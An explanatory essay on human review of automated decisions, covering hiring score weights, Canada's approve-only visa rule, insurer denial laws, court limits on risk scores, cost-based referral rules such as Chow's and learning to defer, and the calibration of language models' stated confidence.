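Rescaling is easy and prevents the largest gaps between a score's official weight and its actual influence, but the two can still differ. If the AI and human scores are correlated, they share some of the variance, and there is no unique way to divide that part between them. An interviewer who sees the AI score first may also let it influence *H*, so that it is partly counted twice. And if the employer interviews only the 40 applicants with the highest AI scores, the AI score has a weight of 100% for everyone else.

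The difference matters under New York City's Local Law 144, where the test is whether a hiring tool outweighs every other criterion. An employer that gives the tool a weight of 30% and the interview 70% would seem to stay below that threshold, even if the tool determines the outcome in two-thirds of the cases where the two conflict. A test based on the share of variance would be harder to evade, but an employer would need data from past applicants to apply it.

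A low weight may also be a mistake. If the AI predicts job performance much better than interviewers do, an employer that limits it to a tenth of the variance will hire worse people. The calculation shows that the employer who chose 30% probably didn't intend a 75% share, but not that 75% is too much. To justify a large share, the employer would need to know how well each score predicts performance, and it observes performance only for the people it hired. Until it has that evidence, a modest weight on rescaled scores loses little and limits the damage if the AI is wrong.

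### Permission to approve but not refuse

A deployer can also let a system approve requests but leave every refusal to a person. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used this rule for visitor visas since 2018, at first for applications from China and India and since January 2022 for those from all countries. Its models sort applications and approve eligibility for the straightforward ones. An officer then carries out security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

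IRCC claims in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the system makes eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software also gives final approval to some other applications, including those for electronic travel authorisations and emergency travel from Ukraine. Officers wrote the rules for both.

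An officer fully reviews each application the system doesn't approve. IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. For visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada, officers still approve most of the applications the tool passes on, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

But officers can still learn something from the lack of an approval. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, and the system approves 500 of the eligible applicants and no one else. Of the 500 who remain, 300 are eligible, so the share of ineligible applicants has risen from 20% to 40%. An officer who knows that the system did not approve a file has a statistical reason to be more suspicious of it, even though the system recommended nothing. Officers are trained to ignore this inference, which is hard because it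 is correct on average.

Hiding the system's result from the officer would help, and IRCC already does something similar with another tool. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool uses patterns from confirmed fraud cases to pick out applications for further verification. IRCC doesn't pass the tool's outputs directly to the officers who decide, to guard against refusals based on the flag alone. For visitor visas, IRCC also checks the system by sending some of the applications that the system would have approved to a full human review. If those files arrived unmarked, they would weaken the officers' inference. Adding 100 such files to the queue in the example would bring it to 600 applications, 33% of them ineligible.

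Sorting can also hurt an applicant without influencing an officer's beliefs. IRCC gives people who were approved to visit Canada in the past ten years as an example of simple cases. First-time travellers can't qualify that way and may wait longer, however strong their applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's official assessment of the visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It argues that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the harm from waiting and uncertainty, and that applicants piece together the decision criteria from one another's experiences. Reddit posts are decent evidence of how little applicants know, though they can't show how officers decide. In *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyers also told New Canadian Media that automated sorting shapes outcomes well before an officer signs a refusal.

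If the system is accurate, a one-way rule wastes some of that accuracy. The system may recognise hopeless applications as reliably as routine ones, and officers who have to read the hopeless ones have less time for difficult cases. The best reply is that the department can discover a wrongful approval if the visitor overstays, but a person wrongly refused never gets the chance to show that they would have gone home on time. A system trained on past decisions would repeat these wrongful refusals, and later data would not correct them.

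Several US states have imposed a similar rule on health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may make that determination. A stricter Texas law, SB 815, passed in 2025, forbids the companies and staff who review insurance claims from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The word "partly" arguably covers an AI's influence on a human decision, such as when a doctor denies care after reading the AI's analysis.

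A patient whose request the tool doesn't approve therefore depends on how carefully the doctor reads it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each, so insurers have the same incentive for nominal review as the employer with 360 unread applications.

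### Rules against relying on an output alone

Another approach lets an output count against someone, but only alongside other grounds. The best-known example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the trial court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The report rated him high on all the tool's risk scales. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the report violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept its workings secret.

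The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the score can't be the determining factor in a sentence. A judge who considers the score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the score is based on data about groups and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

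This cap is easy to satisfy, because a judge nearly always has other grounds, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record. The trial judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but people are bad at telling what influenced them. The cap prevents a sentence based only on the score, but a high score could still add a year to a sentence when the other factors would support either length.

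The other grounds also have to be independent of the output. Police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. Detectives then showed a line-up including his photo to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, who was innocent. Her choice added little to the evidence from the search, because the search had already selected Williams for his resemblance to the thief in the video.

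Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the real thief 80% of the time and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time when he was chosen for reasons unrelated to his appearance. A positive identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. If the innocent suspect was chosen because software found that he closely resembled the thief, the witness might pick him 60% of the time. A positive identification would then multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

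Under the June 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put a person found by face recognition in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime, such as phone location data or a fingerprint. This is a much stronger limit than the one in *Loomis*, because it specifies which kinds of support don't count. California's SB 947 requires employers to corroborate some dismissals, but it lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output.

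Under this limit, the police can't arrest the real thief if the software's match is the only evidence, which is a loss to victims. But a large photo database may contain several people who look like the thief, so even a very accurate comparison of faces can leave considerable doubt about who committed the crime. Detectives can still use the match as a lead and investigate the person identified.

### Limits that depend on the stakes

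Canada's federal government assesses the whole project to decide how much a system may do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to technology that "assists or replaces" officials' judgement, so a department can't avoid the directive by describing a tool as decision support. Before a system goes into use, the department completes a questionnaire that places the system in one of four levels.

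| Level | Expected effects of the decision | Share of maximum score | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | 0–25% | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | 26–50% | The system |
| III | High and difficult to reverse | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision |

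The Government of Canada last amended the Directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The division between Levels II and III appears in both the 2023 text and the draft amendments in the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The draft describes the reviewer's job at the upper levels more fully. People would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and be able to override them. At every level, departments would have to document overrides and use them to find problems.

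The limits on a system depend on its score in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in October 2025, which has 65 questions about risk worth up to 169 points. Only 52 of those points concern the impact of the decision, such as its effects on people's rights, health and income, and another 8 concern the type of decision. The rest depend on the project, the software and the data, so the levels don't measure stakes alone. A system with the maximum for impact and type of decision, and zero on everything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%. That would put it at Level II, where no person has to take part in individual decisions, though few real systems would score zero on everything else.

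The score can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the affected person. If a department earns at least 60 of the 75 points available for consultation and safeguards, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. A project with 95 risk points would drop from 56% (Level III) to 48% (Level II). Because of its other protections, the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the protections work, but the department claims the deduction before the system has decided any cases.

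If the department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must select the lowest-scoring option. This instruction is harder to defend because, on the risk questions, a department that hasn't investigated a danger gets a lower impact level than one that has investigated and found it. Giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage departments to find out.

Officials can still read the output when a human decision is required at Levels III and IV. The requirement does harm when the system is more accurate than the official, who may override correct outputs, and when review delays decisions for everyone. There is still good reason to accept some of this harm when a decision is irreversible. An applicant wrongly refused a small grant can appeal and get the money later, but a successful appeal may come too late for someone wrongly deported to a dangerous country. Catching even a few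 errors of the second kind can justify a good deal of delay, provided the reviewer can recognise them.

Assigning one level to a whole system also ignores differences between the people it affects. One person may apply for a visitor visa to take a holiday that can be postponed, and another to see a dying parent for the last time. A refusal is easy to reverse for the first applicant but does permanent harm to the second. To treat them differently, a department needs a rule based on individual circumstances.

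## Which cases should go to a person?

Referral lets a deployer vary the amount of human review from case to case. A benefits agency might receive 10,000 claims a month and have enough staff to read 1,000 of them properly. If the system settles the other 9,000, the agency has to choose a trigger for referring the 1,000 to staff.

### Chow's rule

Much of the research on this problem starts from a rule by C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. These machines can reject a character when its identity is too uncertain and leave it to a person. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings separately, and in 1970 he worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

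The simplest version takes the cost of one error as the unit. Let *r* be the probability that the output is wrong and *c* the cost of a review. Settling the case automatically has an expected cost of *r*, and sending it to a reviewer who never errs costs *c*, so the deployer should refer the case when *r* > *c*, which means when confidence (1 − *r*) is below 1 − *c*. If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, every case below 95% confidence goes to a person.

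Choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case gives the lowest expected total, because the choice in one case doesn't change the loss in any other. This holds only if the system's confidence is accurate, which it often isn't. Chow's rule also treats all errors as equally bad and all reviews as equally good. Neither is true of benefits decisions, where a wrongful refusal can leave someone without food and caseworkers make mistakes too.

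### Unequal errors and fallible reviewers

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, drop both assumptions. Under their rule, which they present as a standard comparison rather than a discovery, the deployer refers a case when

*r* × c_err > c_h + (1 − *a*) × (*p* × c_FN + (1 − *p*) × c_FP)

The values below are invented for a system that looks for eligible claimants, so a false negative is a wrongful refusal.

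| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Probability that the output is wrong | 0.1 at 90% confidence |
| c_err | Cost of the error if this output is wrong | 1,000 for a refusal, 200 for an approval |
| c_h | Cost of one human review | 30 |
| *a* | Probability that the reviewer decides correctly | 0.9 |
| *p* | Probability that the claimant is eligible, as the system estimates it | 0.1 for a refusal at 90% confidence, 0.9 for an approval |
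| c_FN | Cost of refusing an eligible claimant | 1,000 |
| c_FP | Cost of approving an ineligible claimant | 200 |

The left side is the expected cost of letting the output stand, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. A mistaken reviewer refuses an eligible claimant or approves an ineligible one, which is why *p* appears on the right side.

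For a refusal at 90% confidence, the left side is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The right side is 30 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200) = 58, so a person should review the refusal. For an approval at the same confidence, the left side is 0.1 × 200 = 20. The right side is 30 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 200) = 122, so the approval should stand.

The reason is easier to see with 1,000 claims of each kind:

| 1,000 claims at 90% confidence | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
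|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, automatic | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Refusals, reviewed | 10 | 90 | 30,000 | 58,000 |
| Approvals, automatic | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Approvals, reviewed | 90 | 10 | 30,000 | 122,000 |

Reviewing the refusals leaves the number of errors at 100 but replaces 90 wrongful refusals with 90 wrongful approvals, which cost a fifth as much. Reviewing the approvals does the reverse, at a cost of 30,000.

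The agency should therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each outcome. With these costs, it should refer refusals to a person below about 94.6% confidence and approvals below about 53.6%. A common threshold of 90% would leave refusals between 90% and 94.6% confidence unreviewed. It would also refer approvals at 80% confidence, where a review raises the expected cost from 40 to 114. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) gives another reason for separate thresholds: when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals, and thresholds set for each category can do better.

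The result depends heavily on valuing a wrongful refusal at 1,000. If the agency counted only the money at stake and valued both errors at 200, a refusal at 90% confidence would cost 20 to automate and 50 to review, so no person would review it. Reviewing that refusal is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal is valued above about 533. Whoever sets this value decides how many refused claimants get human review, and that decision is as political as setting the benefit itself.

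The formula also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case and judges independently of the system. A reviewer who copied the system's outputs would correct none of the 100 wrongful refusals and add 30,000 to the total cost.

Yu and colleagues tested the rule on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm salmon. A classifier used weather and river-flow data to label each day warm or safe. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having a person review a label, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" label needs review when its risk of error exceeds 1%, and a "warm" label only when its risk exceeds 33%.

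Over 1,208 test days, acting on every label cost the equivalent of about 2.6 reviews a day, a figure implied by the savings Yu and colleagues report. Tuning the automatic threshold to the unequal costs of different errors cut this to 0.596 without any human review. Chow's rule cut it to 0.416 by sending 31% of days to a person. A more elaborate estimate of the risk of error, which combined six kinds of signal, sent 44% of days to a person and cost 0.567, even though it was slightly better at ranking errors. Most of the saving therefore came from better-tuned automation, and a deployer should compare human review with well-tuned automation before it hires reviewers. The benefits agency could automatically approve every claim with more than a one-in-six chance of being valid, then estimate how much review would add.

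Referral raises accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the system on the referred cases. In the river test, the six-signal method referred even fairly safe days because missing a warm day counted as a serious error, so the classifier was right on about 93% of the referred days. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered the accuracy of the whole process from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. Lower accuracy can still be worth accepting if the remaining errors are less serious.

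### When staff can read only *k* cases

The cost rule may call for more reviews than the staff can carry out. To choose among the cases, the agency should subtract the right side of the formula from the left to get the expected saving from each review, and refer the *k* cases with the largest savings. If fewer than *k* cases have a positive saving, it should refer only those.

| Output | Expected cost if automatic | Expected cost if reviewed | Saving |
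|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at 60% confidence | 400 | 82 | 318 |
| Refusal at 80% | 200 | 66 | 134 |
| Refusal at 90% | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| Approval at 52% | 96 | 92 | 4 |
| Refusal at 96% | 40 | 53 | −13 |
| Approval at 60% | 80 | 98 | −18 |

An agency that reviewed the least confident outputs first would start with the approval at 52% and save 4. If it had time for only one review, it would miss a saving of 318. The agency can also use the ranking to see what another caseworker is worth, since each extra review saves no more than the one before it.

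Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove a version of this for a deployer that can consult a person on at most a fixed share of cases. If the limit is 10%, the cut-off is the expected gain that only a tenth of cases exceed, or zero if fewer than a tenth have a positive expected gain.

A claimant's chance of getting a human reader then depends on who else applied. A refusal with an expected saving of 42 might get a reader in a quiet month, but not after a factory closure brings in hundreds of riskier claims. A fixed threshold treats similar cases the same way, but people wait longer in busy months. I know of no formula for choosing between the two, and for people living on the benefit, the delay may be worse than the lost review.

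A limit on reviews shouldn't become a quota. When Yu and colleagues forced each method to refer an exact share of days, people had to review some cases where review was expected to do harm. The best method also depended on the share referred. One trained on the raw measurements did best at 5% to 10%, Chow's rule at 15% to 20%, and another confidence method at 30% to 50%. A test at 30% is therefore of little use to a deployer that can review only 8% of its cases.

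### When a confidence gate helps

Ranking cases works only if the less confident outputs really are the worse ones. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that act on outputs above a confidence threshold and leave the rest to a fallback such as manual review. Raising the threshold ought to make the remaining outputs more accurate. Doku proves that it never makes them less accurate if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones". For any two confidence levels *a* < *b*, this means

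accuracy of outputs between *a* and *b* ≤ accuracy of outputs at or above *b*

The proof is that moving the threshold from *a* to *b* removes the outputs in between, which can lower the average quality of the rest only if the removed outputs were better on average. Doku concedes that this amounts to requiring higher confidence to go with better outputs. But a deployer can easily check this by sorting past cases into bands of confidence and looking for a band with better results than the bands above it.

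Doku ran the check on 10,000 hospital cases that a system had assigned to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose with each of the five bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. Even so, the gate was of little use because too few cases were near the top. The system could settle only 8% of cases at 86% accuracy, and fewer than 1% at 98.6%.

The check can also fail, depending on what information the system lacks. Using film ratings, Doku measured confidence by the number of past ratings behind each prediction. When the problem was a lack of data about new users, dropping the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the test ratings came from a later period than the training data, dropping the least certain tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035, which was worse than dropping none.

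A count of past ratings measures how much data the system has, but not whether people's tastes have changed. A benefits system with 50,000 past claims from cleaners would still have a high count the week after the rules on working hours changed, even though all those claims predate the new rules. The effects in the film data are only hundredths of a star, so they illustrate how a gate can fail but can't be used to estimate the harm such a failure would do in a benefits office.

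Training a second system to spot exceptional cases didn't solve the problem. Doku trained one to identify predictions with unusually large errors. Given one such prediction and one ordinary one, it picked out the one with the large error about 71% of the time on the training data, but only 61% to 62% of the time on new users, new films or later ratings.

### Where the reviewer does better

A doubtful case is worth referring to a person only if that person would handle it better than the system. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which the referral rule considers the strengths and weaknesses of both the reviewer and the system. In the paper's example, a system is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based only on the system's confidence sends those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the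 system should answer despite its low confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule that minimises errors when reviews cost nothing. Let *x* be the information the system has about a case. The deployer refers the case when

P(reviewer is right | *x*) ≥ P(system is right | *x*)

The system decides a case if it has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer has a 60% chance, but the reviewer decides if those chances are 90% and 97%. A confidence threshold of 80% would wrongly send the first case to the reviewer and leave the second to the system. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach, which applies a constant penalty to each referral, is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

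They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using software in place of human reviewers. In one test, they made the simulated reviewer unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions about younger defendants or male patients. The systems that learned to defer sent it fewer of those cases and more of the others. On the defendants' records, these systems were more accurate than confidence-based ones at every referral rate, and the best combinations of system and reviewer were more accurate than either alone.

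But the simulated reviewer of defendants used information that no judge has, namely whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime. That outcome is part of what the system was predicting. The experiment shows that a system can find a reviewer's strengths when they exist, but not how large those strengths are among real reviewers.

Mozannar and Sontag trained the system and the referral rule together, so that the system could specialise in cases where the reviewer is weak. This helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who could recognise five of ten kinds of object, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for a method that estimated the system's and the expert's confidence separately.

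The advantage was smaller in a test that simulated an average human annotator from real people's labels. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and the confidence method 95.1%, but joint training decided only 52% of cases without a person, compared with 79% for the confidence method. For every 1,000 images, joint training avoided about 12 errors but required 278 more human reviews. It is the better choice only if preventing one error justifies more than 23 extra reviews.

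A reviewer who is fairer than the classifier doesn't guarantee that the two together will be fair either. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a classifier for abusive tweets wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. The simulated reviewer's gap was 3 points, but when tweets were referred to the reviewer based on confidence, the combined system's gap was 45 points.

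Learning to defer requires past cases with both the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. A benefits agency seldom learns the correct answer for people it refused, and its estimates of reviewers' accuracy go out of date when staff leave. If caseworkers are bad at judging self-employed people's income, the method also takes those claims away from them, so self-employed claimants lose human review. That may reduce errors today, but training the caseworkers might be the better remedy.

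### Asking a person about part of a case

Handing a whole case to a person can waste information that the system has. Pugnana and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer depends on two yes-or-no facts, so there are four possible answers. The system has one fact and the person has the other, so each alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. If the person gives the system the missing fact, together they are always right.

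Under this approach, a caseworker could phone a claimant to ask whether a large deposit was a loan, then enter the reply. The system would have better information, but the decision could still be automated, because the caseworker supplied a fact without weighing the case.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, leave the final decision with a person and look for the parts of a case that most need human judgement. They divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and the strength of the evidence. A language model rates all ten, and people rate only a few. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of a human rating is

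(its weight in predicting the outcome)² × (its variance that the AI's ratings leave unexplained)

The size of the disagreement between an AI and a person is a poor guide to which aspects of a paper the person should score. If the AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two corrects the error, and a person can add little. A person can add much more if the AI gives almost every paper the same score for originality. In the study's tests, choosing the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement did clearly worse.

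The tests involved predicting the average reviewer score for each of 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The average error was about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale with ratings from GPT-5-mini alone, 0.481 with human ratings of all ten aspects, and 0.475 with the AI's ratings plus human ratings of three aspects. The rule picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed checklist of those three would have done as well.

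A language model extracted this study's human ratings from existing reviews, so no reviewer actually rated three aspects. The same reviews also supplied the scores to predict. Tan and colleagues accept that this probably inflates the results. When they predicted the scores of different reviewers instead, two aspects still recovered 86% to 94% of the gap between AI ratings alone and the full set of AI and human ratings. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer who rates three aspects still has to read the paper.

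Their rule also never selected ethics for human assessment. Fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned ethics, so the human ratings of it hardly varied and the formula assigned them almost no value. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organisation name such aspects in advance and always have a person assess them, regardless of the formula's result.

### Other triggers

Other triggers can catch some of the confident errors that a confidence threshold misses, and each has its own gaps.

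| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Errors in cases that the system rates as doubtful | Confident errors |
| High stakes | Confident errors with severe consequences | Errors in ordinary cases, and hardship that the file doesn't show |
| Disagreement between models | Errors where the data support more than one answer | Errors that all the models share |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Errors on kinds of case absent from the training data | Familiar-looking cases whose correct answer has changed |
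| Random selection | A small sample of every kind of error | Nearly all individual errors |
| Request by the affected person | Errors that depend on facts the person knows | Errors in the person's favour, and errors nobody challenges |

**High stakes** raise c_FN in the cost rule. If a refusal would make a claimant homeless and the agency values that error at 10,000, even a refusal at 99% confidence costs 100 to automate and about 60 to review. The agency should apply this trigger to refusals only. If it also sent the system's approvals to reviewers with 90% accuracy, they would wrongly refuse one in ten of the eligible claimants, who have the most to lose. This supports one-way rules like Canada's for visitor visas.

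**Disagreement between models** is more useful for choosing which cases to refer when the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of cases, and referring those cases to a person catches 90% of the first model's errors. If both are wrong on the same 8% of cases, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty records, they disagree on only 4%, and referral catches 20% of the first model's errors. A dashboard that shows only how often the models agree would make the second pair look better.

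Disagreement between models can help identify unreliable predictions even where a simple count of past data fails to. Doku trained five versions of the film model that differed only in their random starting points. Dropping the quarter of predictions on which the versions disagreed most reduced the error on the later ratings from 1.024 to 1.001 stars.

**Unfamiliar inputs** are cases that differ from the training data. Yu and colleagues flagged days whose measurements were further from the average training day than those of 95% of training days, and treated the risk of error on flagged days as at least 50%. When they moved the classifier to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule referred only 8% to 36% of days because the classifier's confidence remained high, while the test for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day at all ten stations.

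Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. But a trigger that flags every case doesn't help decide which ones a person should review, so it is better understood as a warning to stop using the system at that station until someone has tested it on local data.

The method also has a flaw when reviewers are fallible, because it raises *r* to 0.5 but leaves *p* unchanged. In the benefits example, an unfamiliar approval at 90% confidence would cost 100 to automate and 122 to review. It would stay automatic because of the 90% confidence that the test has just given reason to doubt. Setting *p* to 0.5 as well lowers the cost of review to 90, so the case goes to a person.

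**Random selection** shows how often the system is wrong in the cases nobody would otherwise read. If the agency carefully checks 300 randomly chosen automatic decisions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Tan and colleagues recommend random full reviews for this reason and because the reviews supply fresh data for updating the referral rule. Random selection is a poor way to catch errors, however, since reviewing 2% of cases at random finds only about 2% of the errors.

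A hurried audit can overstate a system's error rate. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the auditor in 10%, the auditor will disagree with about 108 of every 1,000 decisions, but the system will be wrong in only 9 of those. A second person should review the disagreements before anyone counts them as the system's errors.

**A request from the affected person** is evidence that the decision may be wrong. Under the cost rule, a refusal at 97% confidence doesn't justify a review, because the expected cost is 30 if the decision is automated and about 52 if a person reviews it. Suppose half of wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, but only a tenth of correctly refused claimants do. Among those who ask, 13% were wrongly refused, compared with 3% of all claimants refused at that confidence. The expected cost of letting the refusal stand rises to 134, well above the 61 for a review. The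 request therefore justifies a review even if nobody knows what the system overlooked. However, it comes after the refusal has taken effect, so even a claimant who wins may have gone weeks without money.

Combining triggers quickly increases the number of reviews. If four independent triggers each select 10% of claims, together they send 34% of claims to people. The agency with 1,000 reviews a month might reserve 100 for random checks and 200 for requests, and give the other 700 to the cases with the largest expected savings. It has to reserve reviews for random checks because the ranking doesn't count their main benefit, which is information about other cases. If 400 claimants ask for a review, the agency must take the extra 200 reviews from the ranked cases, hire more staff or make people wait.

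## Can a system's confidence be trusted to pick the cases, and who gets picked?

Suppose the benefits agency refers every claim below 90% confidence to a caseworker. If the system is wrong more often than its confidence implies, mistaken refusals above the threshold take effect without a caseworker reading them. If its confidence tends to be lower for one group of claimants, people in that group wait for a caseworker more often. The agency can check for both problems, but an average across all claims can hide them.

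### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an agency takes past cases with known answers, sorts them into bands by the system's confidence, and compares each band's average confidence with its share of correct outputs. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, did this for six language models that answered 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents. Each model answered every question three times and gave its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for two of the models when they had only the relevant documents.

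| Model | Confidence band | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0–59 | 1 | 40.0% | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 71.2% | 80% |
| Fable 5 | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65% |
| Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces such a table to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

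ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band *b* and n is the total. For Fable 5 this gives (1 × 60 + 5 × 8.8 + 20 × 21.2 + 97 × 0.3) ÷ 123, or about 4.5 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol it gives 15.6. Although Fable 5's overall figure is low, its gap is 21 points in the band between 80% and 89% confidence, where a deployer might well put its threshold. That band has only 20 answers, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

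A system can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't show which outputs are wrong. If it gives every claim 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, its ECE is zero, but the agency can't tell which fifth is wrong. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give about 50%. An agency that refers the least confident tenth of its claims for review only needs the scores to rank claims well, but an agency that weighs the risk of error against the cost of a review also needs the scores to match the actual chance of being correct.

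The risk of error is hardest to estimate accurately where errors are rare. In the river test by Yu and colleagues, the six-signal estimate had to identify risks of about 1% using data from only 1,195 past days, about 98 of them with errors. That helps explain why using the estimate cost more than Chow's rule.

### Averages across groups and over time

Overall calibration can be perfect while the system is badly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose the benefits system gives 1,000 claims a confidence of 90%:

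| Claimants | Claims at 90% confidence | Correct outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Self-employed people | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Self-employed people make up a fifth of these claimants but account for 60 of the 100 errors. A single confidence threshold can't separate their claims from the employees' claims, because all 1,000 have the same confidence.

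Calibration can also fail when the cases change. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured it on questions similar to a model's training data and on unfamiliar ones. With confidence averaged over repeated answers that agreed, the ECE was 17.6 points on the familiar questions and 30.5 on the unfamiliar ones. Extra training aimed at calibration reduced these figures to 9.7 and 18.2, which left the error on unfamiliar questions about as high as it had been on familiar ones before the training. An agency that checks calibration only before launch learns little about how well calibrated the system will be after the benefit rules change.

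### How reliable is a language model's stated confidence?

The simplest way to get a confidence from a language model is to ask for one. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions needed exact arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were nearly impossible to answer without looking something up, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. They scored the models with the *Brier score*:

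Brier score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (p − y)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of being right, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An error at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while an error at 60% adds 0.36, so a model does best by giving its true probability. A model that picked one of four options at random and stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with accurately stated confidence. The questions were designed to expose overconfidence, so these scores may be worse than a deployer would see on routine work. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, did worse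 than the previous generation.

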